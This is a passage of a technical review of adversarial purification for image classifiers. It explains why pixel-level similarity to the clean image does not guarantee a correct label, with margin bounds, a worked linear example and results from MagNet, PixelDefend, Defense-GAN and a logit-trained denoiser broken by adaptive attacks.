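# Does making an attacked image look like the clean original restore the classifier's output?

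## Why an image close to the original can still be misclassified

Adversarial purification defends image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "lorry". An attacker can make a classifier choose the wrong class by changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A purifier tries to undo such attacks by changing each image before it reaches the classifier. Many purifiers are denoisers or reconstruction networks, and their designers often train them to make the output match the clean original pixel by pixel.

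If a purifier turned an attacked image back into an exact copy of the clean original, the copy would get the original's label, but in practice some difference nearly always remains. This difference, the residual, is x̂ − x, where x is the clean image and x̂ is the purifier's output. *DBLP* (2025), a paper on fast purifiers, defines purification as producing an output that closely approximates the clean image and that the classifier labels correctly. Whether an output that meets the first condition also meets the second depends on how the classifier responds to the residual.

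The residual cannot vanish in every case, because different clean images can share the same adversarial counterpart, as Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) point out in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*. A purifier receives only x*, so it cannot determine which original to return.

### From pixels to a label

The classifiers discussed here are chains of layers. The first layer computes many weighted sums of the pixel values and typically sets the negative results to zero. Each later layer does much the same with the numbers from the previous layer. The numbers a layer produces for an image are called its features, or activations. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Classifiers usually then convert the logits into probabilities, which keeps the classes in the same order.

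The size of a change to an image is evidently a poor guide to its effect on a classifier. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and they found hard-to-see changes for every network they studied. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1 per pixel made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

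### Measuring the difference

Pixel distance is the size of the residual in pixel values, and researchers measure it with one of three norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes of all pixels, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change. These can differ greatly for the same residual. For example, a change of 0.03 at each of 10,000 pixels has an L∞ distance of 0.03, an L2 distance of 3 and an L1 distance of 300. Attack budgets often use L∞, and a common limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, which allows each pixel value to move by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

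Papers on image restoration also report scores for how similar the restored image is to the original. PSNR is a logarithmic score that rises as the mean squared pixel error falls. SSIM compares local structure such as contrast and edges, and LPIPS compares the features that a pretrained network computes for the two images.

Feature distance is the difference between the classifier's activations at a given layer for two images. A training objective can penalise pixel distance to the clean image (a pixel-level loss) or feature or logit distance (a feature-level loss). A feature-level loss requires running both images through a classifier during training.

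### How attackers test a purifier

Results for purifiers mean little unless we know what the attacker had access to. In an unaware attack, the attacker computes x* against the classifier alone. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes x* on a different model and relies on it also fooling the target classifier, which it often does. Szegedy and colleagues found that a relatively large fraction of their examples also fooled networks trained separately. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets the purifier and classifier together, looking for an x* whose *purified* version gets the wrong label. A small residual under an unaware attack is therefore weak evidence about an adaptive one, since the adaptive attacker searches for inputs on which the purifier fails.

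Four techniques recur in these tests.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The attack then pulls the image back within the permitted distance from the original, and repeats both steps many times.

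Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines two self-tuning versions of PGD, an attack that searches for the nearest misclassified image, and an attack that does not use gradients. Its settings are fixed, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

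Attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT) against randomised defences, where the gradient from a single run is unreliable. They run the defence several times on the same image and follow the average gradient.

Attackers use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) when a purifier has no usable gradient. They run the purifier as normal, but compute the gradient as though the purifier had returned its input unchanged.

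Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced BPDA in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and used it together with EOT and a third technique on nine defences from a single conference. Seven had appeared strong because their gradients misled the attacker. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

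*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with guaranteed stability, defines robust accuracy as the share of images that the model classifies correctly and that no permitted change can push into another class. Checking every permitted change is generally infeasible for a large network, so most papers report the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy has that second meaning here. It is an upper bound on the share in the tutorial's definition, because a better attack might exist. Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the model classifies correctly.

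How robust a purifier appears can depend on the attack used to test it. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, for a purifier that adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its robust accuracy is 81.45% under BPDA with EOT, 63.6% under AutoAttack and 56.84% under PGD with EOT, all with a budget of 8/255. For another diffusion purifier, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reports 24.06% under an attack that approximates the purifier's real gradient, which is 51.53 points below the figure reported under BPDA. One explanation, from *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), is that BPDA computes gradients as if the purifier were the identity function. This is a fair approximation for blurring and JPEG compression,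 which change an image little, but diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the gradient no longer matches what they do. A high score under BPDA alone is therefore poor evidence that a diffusion purifier works.

### When pixel similarity is enough

There is a condition under which a small pixel distance does guarantee the right label. Let m be the margin of the clean image, meaning the logit of the right class minus the logit of its rival. Suppose that this difference can change by at most L for every unit of distance that the image moves. L is a Lipschitz constant, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. Going from x to x̂ can then reduce the difference by at most L times the pixel distance:

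logit difference at x̂ ≥ m − L · ‖x̂ − x‖

The right-hand side stays positive, and the right class stays ahead of its rival, whenever

‖x̂ − x‖ < m / L.

With more than two classes, the condition has to hold against each rival, so the smallest ratio sets the limit. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses the logit difference in this way. Others use L to bound the L2 change in the whole list of logits. The safe distance is then m/(√2·L), as Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) showed in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The √2 is needed because one logit can fall while the other rises, which closes the gap faster than either change alone.

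The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an image further than m/L from the original may well keep its label. The condition also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the classifier was wrong about the clean image, a perfect purifier restores the wrong label.

The difficulty is that L can be large. Each layer can multiply the residual, so the product of the layers' bounds is an upper bound on L for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues calculated these bounds for AlexNet, an image classifier with eight weighted layers, and got values between 2.75 and 11. Their product is roughly 790,000. With a constant of that size, a margin of 10 would guarantee the label only up to an L2 distance of about 0.00001. This worst-case figure is pessimistic, since the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and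 colleagues warned that large bounds do not prove that adversarial images exist, although small bounds rule them out.

Brau and colleagues measured how the margin of a standard network, a ResNet-56, changed as one CIFAR-10 image was moved towards the decision boundary. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero over an L2 distance of about 0.07. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 pixel values, a change of that length is about a third of one 8-bit step per value. An attack that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an L2 length of about 1.74. If a purifier only shrank such a perturbation, and what remained pointed straight at this boundary, it would have to remove about 96% of the perturbation to restore the label. Brau and colleagues also show a network built to have L = 1, which had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 around the same image. That is more than three times as far, but still only about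 one 8-bit step per value.

The same argument can start at any layer. If L′ bounds how much the remaining layers can change the logit difference per unit of feature distance, the label stays the same when the feature distance at that layer is below m/L′. Few layers remain near the output to enlarge an error, and none remain at the logits, where an L2 distance below m/√2 is enough. This is the basic theoretical argument for feature-level losses, but the guarantee holds only if the purifier achieves a feature distance that small on the attack in question.

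### A worked example

A linear classifier shows why the direction of the residual matters. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the classifier gives each one a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The score is the weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and a positive score means the right class and a negative score the wrong one. Suppose the clean image scores +1.

The attacker changes every pixel by 0.03, always against the sign of its weight. Each pixel then lowers the score by only 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, but all 10,000 contributions have the same sign, so the score falls by 3, to −2. The L2 distance from the clean image is 0.03 × √10,000 = 3. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to argue that a linear model is vulnerable if it has enough inputs, because the change in the score grows with the number of pixels even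 when the largest change to any pixel stays fixed.

If a purifier removes half of the attack, each pixel is off by 0.015, the L2 distance drops to 1.5, and the score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The label is still wrong, even though the image is twice as close to the original as before.

By contrast, a purifier could remove the attack entirely but leave a random error of 0.1 at each pixel, independently and equally likely to be positive or negative. The L2 distance from the original is then 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, more than three times that of the attack. Each pixel shifts the score up or down by 0.001, but the shifts largely cancel. The typical total shift is 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, so the score ends up around 0.9 or 1.1 and the label is correct.

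| Image | Change per pixel | L2 distance | PSNR (dB) | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | – | +1 | right |
| Attacked | 0.03, against the weights | 3 | 30.5 | −2 | wrong |
| Half of the attack removed | 0.015, against the weights | 1.5 | 36.5 | −0.5 | wrong |
| Two thirds removed | 0.01, against the weights | 1 | 40.0 | 0 | undecided |
| Three quarters removed | 0.0075, against the weights | 0.75 | 42.5 | +0.25 | right |
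| Attack gone, random error left | 0.1, random signs | 10 | 20.0 | about +1 | right |

The purifier has to remove more than two thirds of the attack before the label returns, as the margin condition predicts. The weights have an L2 length of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so the score changes by at most 1 per unit of L2 distance. With m = 1 and L = 1, the safe distance is 1. The attack lies in the direction that lowers the score fastest, so the score reaches zero at exactly that distance, and no larger safe distance can be guaranteed. The random residual is ten times the safe distance from the original but does not change the label.

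A squared-error pixel loss is about 44 times lower for the half-removed attack than for the random error, so training with it would favour the image that the classifier gets wrong. A squared loss on the score reverses the ranking, at 2.25 for the half-removed attack and typically 0.01 for the random error. Both losses are zero when the output equals the original, but a trained purifier always leaves some error, and the two losses differ in which errors they penalise only lightly.

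The gap between random and chosen directions also widens as images get larger. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of Classifiers* that a classifier can withstand random noise with a length of about √d times the distance to its decision boundary, where d is the number of input values, provided that the boundary is not too curved. In the example, the boundary is at distance 1 and √d is 100, so random noise would need an L2 length of around 100, or about 1 per pixel, before it could change the label.

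Real networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from clean images to attacked ones crosses many separate linear regions, more than a path in a random direction does. The harmful direction can therefore change along the way, and no single set of weights describes it. In a deep network, the residual also passes through many layers and can grow relative to the signal, an effect called error amplification that experiments with denoisers later measured layer by layer. The linear example therefore supports only the narrower point that pixel distance measures a residual's length but not its direction.

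### Pixels, features and predictions

"Restoring" an image can thus mean bringing its pixel values close to the original's, bringing the classifier's features close to those for the original, or getting the classifier to give the right label. A purifier may achieve one of these without the others. If the pixels match exactly, so do the features and the prediction. If the features at some layer match exactly, so do all later features and the prediction. When the match is approximate, these implications hold only within limits such as m/L.

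Some attacks deliberately change an image's features while keeping its pixels close to the original. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a method by Sabour and colleagues that starts from one image and a target image of another class. It changes the first image within a small L∞ limit until its activations at a chosen hidden layer resemble those of the target. When Sabour and colleagues converted these activations back into pictures, the results resembled the target image. Ordinary attacks also shift features, as a side effect. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared the features of attacked images with those of real photographs and found that the great majority were closer to the class the attacker had aimed for than to the class in the picture. A purifier may therefore bring the pixels closer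 to the original without restoring the features.

Purification can also restore the correct label without closely matching the original's pixels, as in the example with the random residual, and some diffusion purifiers appear to work this way. Shi and colleagues' formulation allows for this. They note that the clean original cannot in general be recovered, so they accept any purified image that stays within a set distance of the *attacked* one and gives a low classification loss. Because the true label is unknown when the system is in use, they minimise a substitute that needs no label and does not include pixel distance to the clean image, such as the error in reconstructing the image from its features.

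## 2014–2018: reconstruction defences and the first test of pixel error against accuracy

An attack adds a faint pattern to an image, so researchers expected that removing the pattern would also restore the right label. Between 2014 and 2018 they built several defences, called purifiers, to do this. They mostly reported accuracy and rarely measured how close the purified images came to the originals.

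### Removing the noise from handwritten digits

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried the idea on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their attacks pushed the error rate of each of four classifiers above 99%. Blurring the images partly reversed this. For one classifier, a mild blur lowered the error on attacked digits from 99.9% to 43.5% but raised the error on clean digits from 1.8% to 2.6%. A stronger blur did worse, with errors of 62.8% on attacked digits and 11.3% on clean ones.

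They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. It was trained to turn attacked digits back into their clean originals and to leave clean digits unchanged. When the training attacks targeted the same classifier as the test attacks, the error on attacked test digits fell to between 2.2% and 2.7%, not far above the error on clean digits. On attacks against the other classifiers, the error was at most 9.2%. Even an autoencoder trained only to remove random noise reduced the error to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

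The expectation held until Gu and Rigazio attacked the autoencoder and the classifier as a single network. The new adversarial digits had an average distortion, computed from the squared pixel changes, of 0.038 to 0.051, compared with 0.084 to 0.098 for the classifiers alone. Adding the autoencoder had therefore made the system easier to fool for an attacker who knew about it.

The margin condition from the previous section helps explain how this can happen. The Lipschitz constant of the combined system is at most the purifier's constant times the classifier's, so a purifier that stretches small differences in some direction can make the whole system more sensitive than the classifier was. A pixel-level loss does not directly discourage this, because it only scores the purifier's output on the training images. Gu and Rigazio suggested a related explanation, that the autoencoder had more "blind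 spots" because it trained without knowledge of the classification objective. They dropped the separate purifier and trained the classifier with a penalty on how strongly each layer responds to changes in its input. This raised the average distortion to between 0.102 and 0.107, only a modest gain over the original classifiers.

### MagNet, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Three later purifiers use models trained only on clean images. Their designers assumed that adversarial images lie outside the set of natural-looking ones, so each purifier moves the input towards images that its model can reproduce or assigns a high probability to.

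Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained an autoencoder to reproduce clean images under a squared-error loss. A detector rejects inputs that differ too much from the training images, and the autoencoder reconstructs the rest before they reach the classifier. On CIFAR-10, an attack designed without knowledge of the defence, which searches for the smallest successful L2 change, reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%. With MagNet, accuracy was 93.7%, counting rejected images as correct. In the examples Meng and Chen displayed, the attacks had no visible pattern, but the residuals after reconstruction had the shape of the original picture. The autoencoder seems to have replaced much of the attack with its own reconstruction error, which affected the classifier less.

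Accuracy fell to 0.1% or less when the attacker knew which autoencoder was in use. Meng and Chen proposed choosing one of several autoencoders at random, and with eight of them accuracy stayed at about 81% against an attack on any single one. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated this defence without access to the defender's networks. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for changes that worked against all of them together. The resulting images fooled MagNet every time on CIFAR-10 and 99% of the time on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the original rose only from 0.30 to 0.45.

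Carlini and Wagner also measured pixel distances for APE-GAN, a similar purifier trained on attacked images. Under an adaptive attack, the attacked images were at an average distance of 4.3 from the originals and the purified images were at 5.8, so the purifier was moving images further from the originals. An adaptive attack can therefore succeed by making the pixel match worse, and such a success is weak evidence about whether a good pixel match would have restored the label.

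*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable each pixel value is given the pixels before it. The method looks for the most probable image within a fixed L∞ distance of the input (16/255 on CIFAR-10). An exact search is infeasible, so it goes through the image in order and picks the most probable permitted value each time. With a standard classifier and attacks that changed pixel values by up to 8/255, accuracy under the strongest attack tested rose from 0% to 46%.

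Song and colleagues' measurements also show that a classifier can still label an image correctly when the image is improbable. Random noise within the same budget made images clearly less probable under PixelCNN, but the classifier still got 87% of them right, compared with 92% of the clean ones.

Song and colleagues expected an attack on the whole PixelDefend system, purifier and classifier together, to be hard. When they tried one, the gradients vanished inside the very deep purifier, and ten hours of computation on 100 images produced no working attack. Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem with BPDA, which does not need the purifier's gradients, and reduced accuracy to 9%. They also found that PixelDefend added no robustness to a classifier already trained on attacked images (adversarial training).

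Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the input with the nearest image that a generator can produce. The generator G is a network that turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image. It learns this in competition with a second network, which tries to tell generated images from real ones. Given an attacked image x*, Defense-GAN searches for the z that minimises

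‖G(z) − x*‖²

and passes the resulting G(z) to the classifier. The search takes a fixed number of gradient steps from each of several random starting points, typically 200 steps from ten points.

This rule minimises the pixel distance to the attacked image rather than the clean original, so a closer fit is not always better. Samangouei and colleagues found that accuracy on attacked digits fell after a certain number of steps because the reconstruction had begun to copy the attack as well.

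The Defense-GAN paper reported accuracies between 91.6% and 98.9% on MNIST for four classifiers under three attacks that took the defence into account. Athalye and colleagues then searched the generator's outputs for images that were close to a clean digit but misclassified. They found one for every digit they tried, at 1.46 times the distortion needed to fool the undefended classifier. Even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these images unchanged, since the generator can produce them exactly, so its output can be close to the original in pixels and still be misclassified.

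The real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly and tends to shift such images, so this attack failed against it. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 55%, but the remaining accuracy was not real robustness. In the 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues searched the generator's inputs directly and averaged over small random changes to the image. This attack reduced accuracy to 3% within the same distortion budget, and to 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes Defense-GAN as broken by this work.

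### Two denoisers and one pixel loss

These attacks showed that the purifiers were not robust, but they did not show whether lower pixel error means higher accuracy, which requires measuring both on the same images. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) did this in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their classifier was a pretrained Inception v3, and they kept its weights fixed.

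The 210,000 attacked training images came from 30,000 photographs, 30 from each class, each attacked in seven ways. Four of the attacks took a single gradient step, one against Inception v3, one against each of two other classifiers, and one against all three together. The other three attacks took two, four or eight smaller steps against all three classifiers together. The limit on the change to each pixel varied at random between 1/255 and 16/255 of the full pixel range.

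Liao and colleagues tested on 10,000 other photographs, with budgets of 4/255 and 16/255 (strength 4 and strength 16 below). One test set contained single-step attacks on Inception v3 and four-step attacks on the three classifiers together. They call these attacks "white-box", but concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper term. In this report they are unaware attacks. The second test set contained transfer attacks computed on Inception v4, a classifier not used in training.

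They compared two purifiers. One was a convolutional autoencoder, which passes the whole image through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it from there. Fine detail tends to get lost on the way. The other was a U-Net, which adds direct connections from early layers to later layers of the same resolution, so that detail can bypass the narrow part. This U-Net also does not rebuild the image. It estimates the noise and subtracts the estimate from the input:

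x̂ = x* − dx̂

where dx̂ is the estimated noise. Both networks trained on the same pixel-level loss, the L1 distance between the purified image and the clean one.

The table gives the average absolute pixel error on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by the accuracy of Inception v3 on the same images.

| Purifier | Clean images | Unaware, strength 4 | Unaware, strength 16 | Transfer, strength 4 | Transfer, strength 16 |
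|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 76.7% | 0.0177 / 14.5% | 0.0437 / 14.4% | 0.0176 / 61.2% | 0.0451 / 41.0% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 / 58.3% | 0.0359 / 51.4% | 0.0360 / 36.7% | 0.0360 / 55.9% | 0.0369 / 48.8% |
| U-Net | 0.0150 / 75.3% | 0.0140 / 20.0% | 0.0164 / 13.8% | 0.0140 / 67.5% | 0.0181 / 55.7% |

Under unaware attacks at strength 16, the U-Net removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. The autoencoder left more than twice as much error as the U-Net, but the classifier's accuracy with it was 36.7%. At strength 4, the autoencoder doubled the pixel error, from 0.0177 to 0.0359, and raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%.

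These figures average over two kinds of attack, which Liao and colleagues' supplement reports separately. For the single-step attack at strength 16, the U-Net cut the error from 0.0613 to 0.0159, but accuracy fell from 23.9% to 21.8%. For the four-step attack, the autoencoder increased the error from 0.0260 to 0.0354, but accuracy rose from 4.8% to 35.8%. Pixel error also ranked the two attacks in the wrong order, since the four-step attack changed the pixels less than half as much as the single-step attack but lowered accuracy more.

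The gap between the two purifiers could come from their different architectures rather than from the residual. Comparing the U-Net's results on clean and attacked photographs avoids this problem. On clean photographs, its output had an average error of 0.0150, and Inception v3 classified 75.3% of the outputs correctly. On photographs attacked at strength 16, the error was 0.0164 and accuracy was 13.8%. Accuracy differed by more than 60 points, although the purifier and classifier were the same and the pixel error was nearly the same.

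The autoencoder's row suggests that a residual does less harm when it does not push images towards a particular wrong class. The autoencoder's error stayed between 0.0359 and 0.0369 for clean and attacked images at every attack strength, so most of it must come from the autoencoder's own loss of detail. That loss lowered accuracy on clean images by 18 points, but it does not favour any one wrong class. In this respect it resembles the random residual in the linear example, which was much larger than the attack but did not change the label.

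Against transfer attacks, though, lower pixel error did go with higher accuracy. At strength 16, the U-Net reduced the error from 0.0451 to 0.0181 and raised accuracy from 41.0% to 55.7%, compared with 48.8% for the autoencoder. At strength 4, the U-Net raised accuracy by about six points, while the autoencoder lowered it by five. A plausible reason is that an attack designed on Inception v4 finds directions that are only partly harmful to Inception v3, so removing some of the attack may be enough. When an attack is aimed at Inception v3 itself, whatever remains still points where that classifier is weakest. Liao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

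### Following the residual through the layers

To see why the U-Net's small residual was so damaging, Liao and colleagues measured it at every layer of the classifier. Let f_l(x) be the features of the clean image at layer l, and let x_p be any altered version of that image. Their measure is

E_l = ‖f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where the bars stand for the L1 norm. The numerator is the feature distance at layer l. The denominator is the size of the clean features there, which makes layers with large and small activations comparable. A value of 0.1 means that the total change amounts to a tenth of the total activation. A rise in E_l from one layer to the next is error amplification.

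They averaged E_l over 30 randomly chosen images, which they had attacked in four steps at strength 16 against the three classifiers together. They plotted it separately for the attacked images, the U-Net's outputs, images with random Gaussian noise, and the outputs of a second U-Net trained on logits instead of pixels. The curve for the pixel-trained U-Net starts well below the curve for the attacked images, consistent with its low pixel error, but rises through the layers. At the top layer it is almost as high as the curve for the attacked images and far above the curve for random noise. Most of the U-Net's advantage in pixel distance has disappeared by the time the classifier chooses a label.

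The classifier enlarges some errors much more than others, and the pixel-trained U-Net leaves behind errors of the kind that grow. A residual that starts out smaller in pixel distance can therefore end up larger after the classifier enlarges it. This fits the earlier result by Fawzi and colleagues that classifiers tolerate far more random noise than noise in a chosen direction.

The evidence covers only 30 images, one classifier and one type of attack. E_l also reduces each layer to a single number, so it does not show which features changed or towards which class. Later work approached that question with pictures of feature maps. But E_l does connect the pixel result with the accuracy result, because the purifier trained on pixel error brought the pixels closer to the original while leaving the top-layer features almost as wrong as before.

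### Training on features, logits and labels

If the error that matters is the one near the output, a purifier could train on that error directly. Liao and colleagues kept the U-Net and the training images and changed only the loss. The new loss is the feature distance at a chosen layer l:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

again with the L1 norm. During training, the gradient passes back through the fixed classifier into the purifier, so the purifier learns which pixel changes affect layer l. Later defences often added a term like this to a pixel-level loss, but here it replaced the pixel loss entirely.

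They tried two choices of layer. The feature-trained version used the last convolutional layer, whose activations the classifier averages and turns into class scores. The logit-trained version used the logits. Neither needs the true label. A third version was trained on the true labels with the classifier's ordinary classification loss, so it did not compare the purified image with the clean original at any layer.

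The results appear below alongside those of the leading ImageNet defence at the time, an Inception v3 adversarially trained on attacks from several models.

| Defence | Clean images | Unaware, strength 4 | Unaware, strength 16 | Transfer, strength 4 | Transfer, strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
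| U-Net, feature loss | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| U-Net, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| U-Net, class-label loss | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| Adversarial training, no purifier | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |

Replacing the pixel loss with the logit loss raised accuracy under unaware attacks at strength 16 from 13.8% to 69.2%, without lowering accuracy on clean images. The architecture and data were the same, so the difference comes from the loss. The E_l curves are consistent with this, since the logit-trained U-Net's error at the final layer was far below that of the pixel-trained one and close to the level for random noise.

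The class-label version was the most accurate under unaware attacks, at 73.2%, and slightly less accurate than the logit version on clean images and transfer attacks. Liao and colleagues considered the differences among the three versions insignificant and adopted the logit version as their default. The class-label result is still relevant to what a purifier has to restore, because a purifier trained without comparing its output with the clean image, in pixels or in features, recovered the label about as often as those trained to match features.

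Two further tests showed that what the logit-trained purifier had learned about the attacks carried over to another classifier and to new classes of object. Liao and colleagues placed the purifier trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, which has a different architecture, and accuracy under the same unaware attacks at strength 16 rose from 38.4% to 71.7%. A purifier trained with the ResNet itself reached 72.9%. The ResNet was not entirely new to the first purifier, however, because the training attacks had included some against a ResNet. They also trained a purifier on photographs from 750 of the classes and tested it on the remaining 250, where accuracy at strength 16 rose from 15.3% to 65.7%.

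Stronger transfer attacks narrowed the logit-trained purifier's lead. In the supplement, Liao and colleagues report an eight-step attack at strength 16, computed on five classifiers together. The purifier kept 59.4% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for adversarial training and 22.8% for the unprotected classifier. A feature-trained version won the defence track of a competition at NIPS 2017, ahead of 106 other teams. The organisers scored each defence against the attacks the teams submitted.

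### More pixel noise than the attack

Liao and colleagues found that the logit-trained purifier restored the label in most cases, even though its output images differed more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images did.

To find out what it was doing, they compared the noise that each purifier removed with the noise that the attacker had added. The true noise is dx* = x* − x, and the removed noise is dx̂ = x* − x̂. If purification were perfect, the two would be equal at every pixel. Liao and colleagues plotted one against the other and fitted a straight line through the origin:

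dx̂ = k · dx*

The pixel-trained U-Net had a slope k below 1, so it removed only part of the attack. The logit-trained U-Net had a slope above 1, so on average it subtracted more than the attacker had added, and its points were widely scattered around the line.

A little algebra connects this with the residual. Write the removed noise as k · dx* + e, where e is the scatter around the line. The residual is then

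x̂ − x = dx* − dx̂ = (1 − k) · dx* − e

The first term is what remains of the attack, and the second is new noise from the purifier. The first term is a weaker copy of the attack that still points in the harmful direction when k is below 1, and it points the opposite way when k is above 1. In the previous section's linear example, where the attack lowered a score of +1 by 3, the score after purification is 3k − 2 if the new noise cancels out. A k of 1.1 would give +1.3, which is above the clean image's score.

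Liao and colleagues concluded that the logit-trained purifier removes much of the adversarial noise, as the strong correlation between removed and true noise indicates, and also adds other changes that help the classifier. The extra pixel noise results from the training objective, because the logit loss does not penalize pixel changes that leave the logits unchanged.

In the supplement, Liao and colleagues directly tested how much of the pixel-trained U-Net's failure came from removing too little noise. They doubled the noise that the U-Net subtracted, which brought its slope close to 1, and changed nothing else.

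| Purifier | Clean images | Unaware, strength 4 | Unaware, strength 16 | Transfer, strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Pixel loss, removed noise doubled | 73.7% | 40.7% | 50.8% | 67.4% |
| Logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

Doubling the pattern that the pixel-trained U-Net subtracted closed about two thirds of the gap to the logit-trained version at strength 16, and a little over a third at strength 4, when attacks were made without knowledge of the defence. The U-Net had evidently found much of the right pattern but subtracted too little of it.

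The L1 loss itself may encourage the network to underestimate the noise. When the network cannot determine exactly what the attacker did to a pixel, the estimate that minimises expected L1 error is the median of the possibilities, which is close to zero if the noise could plausibly have either sign. Underestimating the noise then minimises expected pixel error, even though the classifier is most sensitive to a faint remainder of the attack. Liao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the low slope.

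The doubling result therefore weakens the claim that pixel training teaches a purifier nothing useful about attacks. Pixel error is still a poor measure of success, because training on it produced a level of noise removal that gave 13.8% accuracy when a cruder setting of the same network gave 50.8%. Even after the correction, a gap of 18 points remained at strength 16 and more than 34 points at strength 4.

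### An attack on the whole system

All of these accuracies depend on an attacker who ignores the purifier. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, instead ran an ordinary PGD attack on the purifier and classifier together, using the code and trained models that Liao and colleagues had released. Because the purifier is an ordinary network with no random elements, they could compute its gradient exactly, without BPDA or EOT.

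With a budget of 4/255, Athalye and Carlini reduced accuracy to 0% and could make the system output any wrong class they chose, with 100% success. Liao and colleagues had reported 75.2% accuracy for the logit-trained purifier under attacks of the same strength by attackers unaware of the defence. Athalye and Carlini argued that security against unaware attackers is of little use in practice, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Carlini and Wagner had originally defined the unaware attacker as an extremely weak one, to show that some defences failed even against it.

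The note shows that the denoiser does not make the classifier robust, even with a loss based on high-level features instead of pixels. Gu and Rigazio had found the same problem in 2014 with a denoiser trained on pixels. Both denoisers were differentiable networks, so an attacker could treat each one as the first few layers of a larger classifier.

Liao and colleagues measured pixel error and accuracy on a fixed set of attacked images. The U-Net reduced the pixel error by more than half without restoring the labels, while the logit-trained version restored most labels but increased the error. This comparison still holds whether or not the defence is robust, because a stronger attack would produce different images and would not change these measurements.

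The adaptive attack also does not show that matching the logits is insufficient. By the margin condition, whenever Athalye and Carlini turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, the purified image's logits must have been at least m/√2 from the clean logits in L2 distance. The logit-trained purifier had learned to match logits on the attacks in its training set, and the adaptive attacker found images where it failed to match them. The pixel-trained U-Net failed differently. Under unaware attacks, it came closer to the clean pixels than any purifier it was compared with, yet the classifier still chose the wrong class.

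## 2018–2025: what visualisations of features show

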